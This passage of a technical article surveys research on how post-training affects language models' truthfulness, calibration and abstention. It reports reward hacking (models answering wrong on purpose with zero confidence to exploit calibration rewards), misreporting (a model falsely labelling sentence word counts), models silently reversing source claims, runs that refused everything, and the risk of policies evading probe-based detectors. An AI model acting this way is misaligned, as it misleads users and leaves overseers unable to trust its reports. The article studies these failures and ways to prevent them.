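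In Olmo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released a version from every training stage, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. On textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at this stage and stayed near zero through reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. For these judgements, the harm came from learning to imitate example answers rather than from training on preferences.

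To locate the change, Laubrock swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned models. Halfway through the network, swapping activations at the text being judged did not affect the authorship answers, but swapping them at the question and the answer prompt after the text transferred the whole change. The Apertus base model's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.42 with the fine-tuned model's activations there, and the fine-tuned model's d′ rose from −0.04 to 0.41 with the base model's. So at that depth the models differed in how they used the text to answer, rather than in how they represented it.

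This wasn't true at every layer. In the lower layers of Apertus, part of the difference was in the activations of the text. In Olmo 2, most of the improvement on negated statements first appeared in the activations of the statement itself, so post-training had changed what this model represented as well as its readout.

The fine-tuning data may explain why the two judgements moved in opposite directions. Laubrock searched the Olmo 2 and Apertus data and counted or estimated more than 2,000 requests in each to judge whether a statement was true or false. The search found no requests to judge who had written a text.

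A training experiment tested this idea. Laubrock fine-tuned the Olmo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgements of who had written a news article. In one version the labels were correct, and in another they were random. The resulting answers had these d′ values:

| Texts judged | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | 0.13 | 4.28 |
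| Local newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chats | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on 2,000 correct labels was enough to make the model's answers use information it already represented. It also made the model worse than chance at judging chats, although a probe could still distinguish AI-written chat messages from human ones. Features that indicate AI writing in news articles indicate human writing in chats, but the model had learned to treat them as signs of AI writing everywhere. Across the 300 chats, its answers had a correlation of 0.68 with the output of a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news articles in the base model.

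The experiment shows that training examples can determine how a model uses an internal signal. It doesn't show that such examples caused the decline in the released models, since adding only the ordinary conversations didn't reproduce it. Larger models may also fail differently. In a pilot study, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own chat messages as AI-written, but its confidence ratings ranked the whole set of messages much better than chance. That looks more like a misplaced threshold than a reversed signal.

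### When a model overrides its source

An internal signal can also influence an answer when it shouldn't. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise short documents that each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Every document had two versions, identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made a conflicting claim. A summary was faithful if it reported the document's claim, true or not, and models could note disagreement separately. The researchers subtracted the share of faithful summaries for the conflicting versions from the share for the acceptable ones.

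Every model had a gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised only 67% of the conflicting documents faithfully, a gap of 32 percentage points. The gap was near zero for political, moral and other questions on which models hold no firm position. The models therefore distinguished between the claims internally, and this changed their summaries.

The gap grew during post-training. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, it was 4 points after imitation training and 31 points after DPO, and training with verifiable rewards left it at that level. The errors also became harder to notice. On documents about health, science and social bias, the share of summaries that reversed the claim with no note to the reader rose from 6% to 47% after DPO.

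Zahraei and colleagues are cautious about blaming DPO, since imitation accounted for over 40% of the final gap in their own training run. The preference data may matter more than the algorithm. When they rebuilt the data to favor faithful summaries, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The setting also matters, as models responding to real social media posts with health misinformation mostly softened the claim and almost never reversed it.

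The internal signal may concern danger or offensiveness as much as truth. When the models had to answer a question from the document instead of summarising it, the average gap was 31 points for safety-related claims and under 10 for plain factual and mathematical errors. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found a direction that separated the two versions of a document. Steering along this direction raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93%, but it had little to do with checking facts. The researchers call it an "override direction".

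### Why training doesn't require the connection

Language models have internal signals that track truth, but the signals are imperfect and partly reflect how familiar or plausible a statement is. Without outside information, no part of a model compares a statement with the world, and no internal signal can supply a fact that the model hasn't learned and can't work out. The signals determine the answer in some models and tasks but not in others. The 4-billion-parameter model in the reasoning task used nearly all the information a probe could find, while the Apertus base model ranked negated statements backwards.

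The training objectives depend only on a model's outputs, so they allow a model either to have an internal check on truth or to lack one. Pretraining scores the probability the model gives to the next token. The KL-penalised objective uses the answer's score and its probability under the policy and the reference model, but no activations. If two networks agree on the probability of every answer, they receive the same reward, even if one also contains a perfect truth detector that has no effect on its output.

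Training can even weaken an existing connection between the internal signal and the model's output without changing the signal itself. Suppose a reference model outputs "I don't know" 90% of the time when a library's name is unfamiliar and 10% of the time when it is familiar. As before, assertions score 1.5 points more than abstentions, and β is 0.5. At the optimum, the odds of an assertion are about 20 times those of the reference model in both cases. The trained model abstains 31% of the time for unfamiliar names and less than 1% of the time for familiar ones. Abstention is still more likely for unfamiliar names, but the model makes an assertion about them most of the time. With β at 0.2, abstention falls below 1% in both cases.

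Villuri and colleagues found this kind of failure, in which the order is preserved but the threshold is wrong. Their model showed this failure before any preference training, but a uniform reward for sounding sure would also produce it. Laubrock's results show that real training can disturb the order too.

Training leads a model to base its answers on an internal signal when doing so earns more reward. Rewarding correctness encourages this wherever the signal helps predict which answer is right. Developers can also include a probe's reading of the signal in the reward.

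## Rewards for accuracy and admitted uncertainty

The rewards described so far mostly depend on approval or count "I don't know" as an error. Since 2025, researchers have tested rewards that credit a model for stating its uncertainty, or for making only claims that documents support.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program compared the answer with the known solution, and the reward was

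$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. The method's name is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

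The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals its probability p of being right, and it is then p². At p = 0.3, stating 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.4. Because p² grows with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

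RLCR counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so abstaining can earn at most 0, and only when the stated confidence is zero. A guess with an honestly stated confidence earns more than that on average, however small its chance of being right. RLCR therefore trains a model to guess and state a low confidence when it is unsure, and the user decides what confidence is too low to act on.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward and, for comparison, with a reward for correctness alone. They used two training sets, one of maths problems and one of HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs.

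| Training set | Reward | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

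Calibration improved greatly on the task used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tasks, the correctness reward worsened calibration relative to the base model and RLCR improved it, but a calibration error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large.

The HotpotQA result comes from a setting where uncertainty is fairly easy to judge, because the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model could often detect that evidence was missing, which is easier than detecting a gap in its own memory.

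RLCR also corrected the overall level of the model's confidence more than it improved the model's ability to pick out errors. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.69. The token probabilities of the model trained on correctness alone were far too high overall, but they separated the answers slightly better, with an AUC of 0.72. On the other tasks, RLCR did better, at 0.68 against 0.60.

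Prompting improved calibration far less than changing the reward did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that reasoning.

### Rewards that make deliberate errors pay

Rewarding calibration alone, with R = −(q − c)², can favor useless answers. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p as its confidence, it earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 at p = 0.3. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports zero confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and earns 0.

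Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have this flaw. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, and suppose that honest confidence already earns the most. The value of an honest answer is V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and its slope is

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

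The other terms in the derivative, p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p), add up to zero because q = p is the best choice. A model never gains by picking a worse answer if V never falls as p rises, which requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the gap between them is smallest near zero confidence, so it is enough to check the condition there.

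RLCR just passes this test, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier term counted double, a right answer at zero confidence would earn −1 and a wrong one 0, so the reward would fail. A model that honestly reported its probability p of being right would then earn p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative below p = 0.5. On any question in that range, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. With a logarithmic score (1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence), the same is true below about p = 0.65.

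Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with two source paragraphs removed at random, and measured accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
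| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two gameable rewards in the middle of this range did the most relative damage on hard questions, where a model can gain the most reward by answering wrong on purpose. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Models don't always learn to exploit the loophole. On one set of maths problems, doubling the Brier term made almost no difference, while on another it reduced accuracy to about zero. A reward without a loophole may still be hard to learn from. On the second maths set, training with one such reward led to 33% accuracy on the easy problems, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded.

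The same paper connects these rewards to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. An exam that sets the penalty at t/(1 − t) makes guessing pay only above a confidence of t. Treat a model that states confidence q as having answered in every exam with a threshold below q, and average over exams with weight 2(1 − t):

$$f(q) = \int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-q)^2, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

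These are exactly the RLCR rewards. So a single stated probability can replace a series of exams with different penalties, which helps when developers don't know how harmful an error will be for a particular user.

### A separate reward for "I don't know"

A simpler approach fixes one confidence threshold in advance. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for an answer that matches the reference answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be correct.

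The earlier GRPO example had two right answers, three wrong answers and three abstentions. The usual reward gave wrong answers and abstentions the same advantage, −0.58. With the three-way reward, the average reward is −0.125, and the advantages are +1.44 for right answers, +0.16 for abstentions and −1.12 for wrong answers.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared the three-way reward with one that gave −1 to everything except a right answer. They ran the comparison with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

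| Retrieved documents | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| | Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Yes | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| | Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

This table separates the effects of training from those of search. Documents from search gave the untrained model facts it lacked, raising correct answers by 8.7 points. Wrong answers fell by only one point, because the model mostly answered questions it would otherwise have declined. Without documents, training with the three-way reward cut wrong answers by 28 points and correct ones by 1.4, as the model declined more often when it lacked the facts.

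Accuracy on CRAG was about 4 points lower with the three-way reward than with the right-or-wrong reward. The gap was wider when averaged over CRAG and three datasets the model hadn't trained on, with accuracy using retrieval at 44.4% instead of 52.2%.

Wei and colleagues also checked for excessive refusal. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model to reply "I don't know" to every training question it had failed 256 times in a row. That model declined 91.3% of school maths problems, which were not part of the training, and solved 2.4%. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training, so it had not simply learned to refuse unfamiliar questions.

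Changing the reward for abstention moves the threshold. With documents, the CRAG results were:

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining, but they judged the three versions by a score that matches that reward: it subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives nothing for an abstention. If an abstention counts as half a right answer, the +0.5 version scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best setting depends on how much harm an error does.

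### Checking prose against documents

The methods above need a stored answer, which most prose doesn't have. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, checked whole responses against web pages instead. Before training, they collected up to ten pages for each prompt. During training, a search program picked the passages most relevant to the model's response, and a larger language model checked the response for contradictions with them. The reward was 0 if it found any and 1 otherwise.

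This reduced the average number of claims in Qwen3 8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims that disappeared were wrong or unsupported.

On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% after training, and the model abstained on 55.2% of questions. Correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18%. When told to always give its best guess, the model got 20.6% right, against 20.2% before training, so it had become more selective without losing knowledge. Its scores on maths, coding and general chat stayed about the same.

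The reward has a weakness, though, since an abstention scores as high as a correct answer. In the library example, the optimum at β = 0.1 is 86% abstentions and 14% true answers. Only the KL penalty keeps a model from abstaining on questions it can answer. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak in one experiment, the model learned to avoid contradictions by writing very short, uninformative responses. The reward also doesn't penalize false claims that the retrieved pages don't mention.

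Other rewards give partial credit. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) splits a response into T claims, counts the F claims that search results support, and adds up three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference response}]$$

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and quality as judged by a language model. An incorrectly formatted response gets a fixed penalty instead. The detail term discourages a model from keeping its accuracy high by saying almost nothing, but it also rewards padding that is true. The accuracy term also slightly favors longer responses, since 16 supported claims out of 20 score 0.76 while 8 out of 10 score 0.73, although both are 80% supported.

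When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with a reward based on supported claims, its hallucination rate in long answers fell nearly as much as with their own all-or-nothing reward. But its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it only to 53.9. The model trained on supported claims had learned to write vague, safe statements and true remarks that didn't address the question.

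An independent test gives reason for caution about this line of work. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five published methods, including the three-part reward, and couldn't fully reproduce the results of any. When they applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on the same four datasets, none substantially improved on the original model. The three-part reward raised correct answers on SimpleQA from 3.4% to 5.2%, but wrong answers rose from 15% to 53% because the model abstained much less. That reward is meant for long answers, but its gain on biographies was also tiny, and 36% of the responses contained true claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

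Another of the five methods, KnowRL, gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing earns more reward on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 67%. When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the model ended up refusing everything in several runs.

In these small-scale reproductions, the researchers trained each method once, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and gave the three-part reward a tenth of its published training steps. They didn't test TruthRL or the all-or-nothing reward. Their most general finding was that measured accuracy depends on the source used to check it. When they checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, more than the difference between most of the methods. A reward that relies on retrieved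 evidence also depends on the source, since a true claim with no supporting page looks like a false one.

### Teaching the missing facts

All these rewards work mainly by removing false claims, and a model that abstains still doesn't know the answer. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the missing facts. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones during pretraining. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the right answer, Yungay Province, only 29th among its 50 most likely candidates.

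Their method extends the pretraining of a base model. For each question, they paired the correct answer with wrong answers that the model tended to give. They then trained the model with DPO on these pairs, to make the wrong answers less likely, and with the ordinary next-token loss on the correct answers. The comparison data came from a database of facts, so no person or grader model had to judge the answers.

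Accuracy on PopQA rose from 13.1% to 37.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 19.4% to 63.4% for one with 14 billion. Ordinary continued pretraining on the same facts raised the smaller model's accuracy to 30.0%. DPO alone lowered it to 9.7%, probably because DPO can widen the gap in probability between two answers by making the wrong one less likely without making the right one more likely.

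The models trained on PopQA's own questions and answers, so these gains mostly measure how well they stored the supplied facts. They don't show that the models became more truthful about anything else. The smaller model also got worse at other tasks. Its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.1, and it lost nearly 3 points on school maths. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether it became more willing to abstain.

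### Probes as rewards

Looking up every claim in a long answer is expensive. A probe is much cheaper, if the model's activations already indicate which claims are doubtful. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built a reward from probes on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and a second estimates whether each is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a new prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct that claim.
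3. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the reply. The reward multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and relevance.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring retractions and corrections more likely.

The probes were trained on judgments from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Scoring with the probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

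The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of that, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from fixing or retracting flagged claims, and 35 came from inserting those corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The last two reductions require the probes to run whenever someone uses the model. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 30% even with the original model.

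The probes detected 56% of false claims, and the trained model handled 58% of those properly. In ordinary use it still made about 63 claims per answer, so the 10-point reduction didn't come from making fewer claims. Performance on standard tests was nearly unchanged, though repeated corrections occasionally caused the text to degenerate.

### How training can spoil a signal

Training against a detector is risky because a policy can raise its reward either by making fewer false claims or by making false claims that the detector misses. If the detector reads the policy's own activations, training can also change those activations until it no longer detects false claims. When the warnings disappear, the developer can't tell whether the policy has stopped making false claims.

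Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's text, so the policy couldn't change how its text was represented except by writing something different. It might still have found wordings that fooled the probes, but Gemini's separate checks showed real improvement, and the probes still ranked corrections well on the trained model's activations. The researchers warn that these results might not hold with longer training. Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so any consistent mistakes it makes would affect both the reward and the evaluation.

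### Separately rewarded confessions

Training can also make a model's account of its own behaviour less reliable. If developers penalise a model for admitting that it cut corners, it can learn to avoid the penalty by admitting less. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where a model can report itself, collect a reward for reporting,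 and keep what it gained by misbehaving.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right. In its confession, the model reported that the answer hadn't met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. How good that is depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it broke them in 60% of cases, it failed to confess about one time in fourteen, but if it broke them in 20%, it failed to confess more than one time in five.

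OpenAI also trained a model using a weak grader that was easy to fool. As the model learned to exploit this grader, its main answers got worse by a stronger grader's standard. But its confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak grader scored them. OpenAI attributes this to honest accounts usually being easier to support with evidence than invented ones.

The method exposes errors but doesn't prevent them. It is limited for factual accuracy because most missed confessions occurred when the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. A model that gives the wrong opening hours without recognising the error can't confess it, although it could still report that it was unsure. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says it hasn't trained confessions at large scale.

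### Accuracy rewards in developers' 2026 recipes

Some developers, such as Z.ai with GLM-5, now describe rewards for factual accuracy in their training. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, gives more detail about a reward for long research tasks, in which the model searches for documents and writes a report with citations.

To compute that reward, the system splits the report into claims. It then fetches the documents cited in each paragraph, and a language model checks the paragraph's claims against them. The system also checks claims against one another. The reward also scores relevance and clarity, with penalties for vague language and unnecessary jargon, which should make it harder for true but unhelpful text to score well.

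The reward teaches the model to stay close to its sources, and search has to find those sources each time someone uses the model. Since the check compares a claim with the cited document, it can't catch an error in the document itself. For example, if a library's website still lists last year's Sunday hours, a report that repeats them passes the check.
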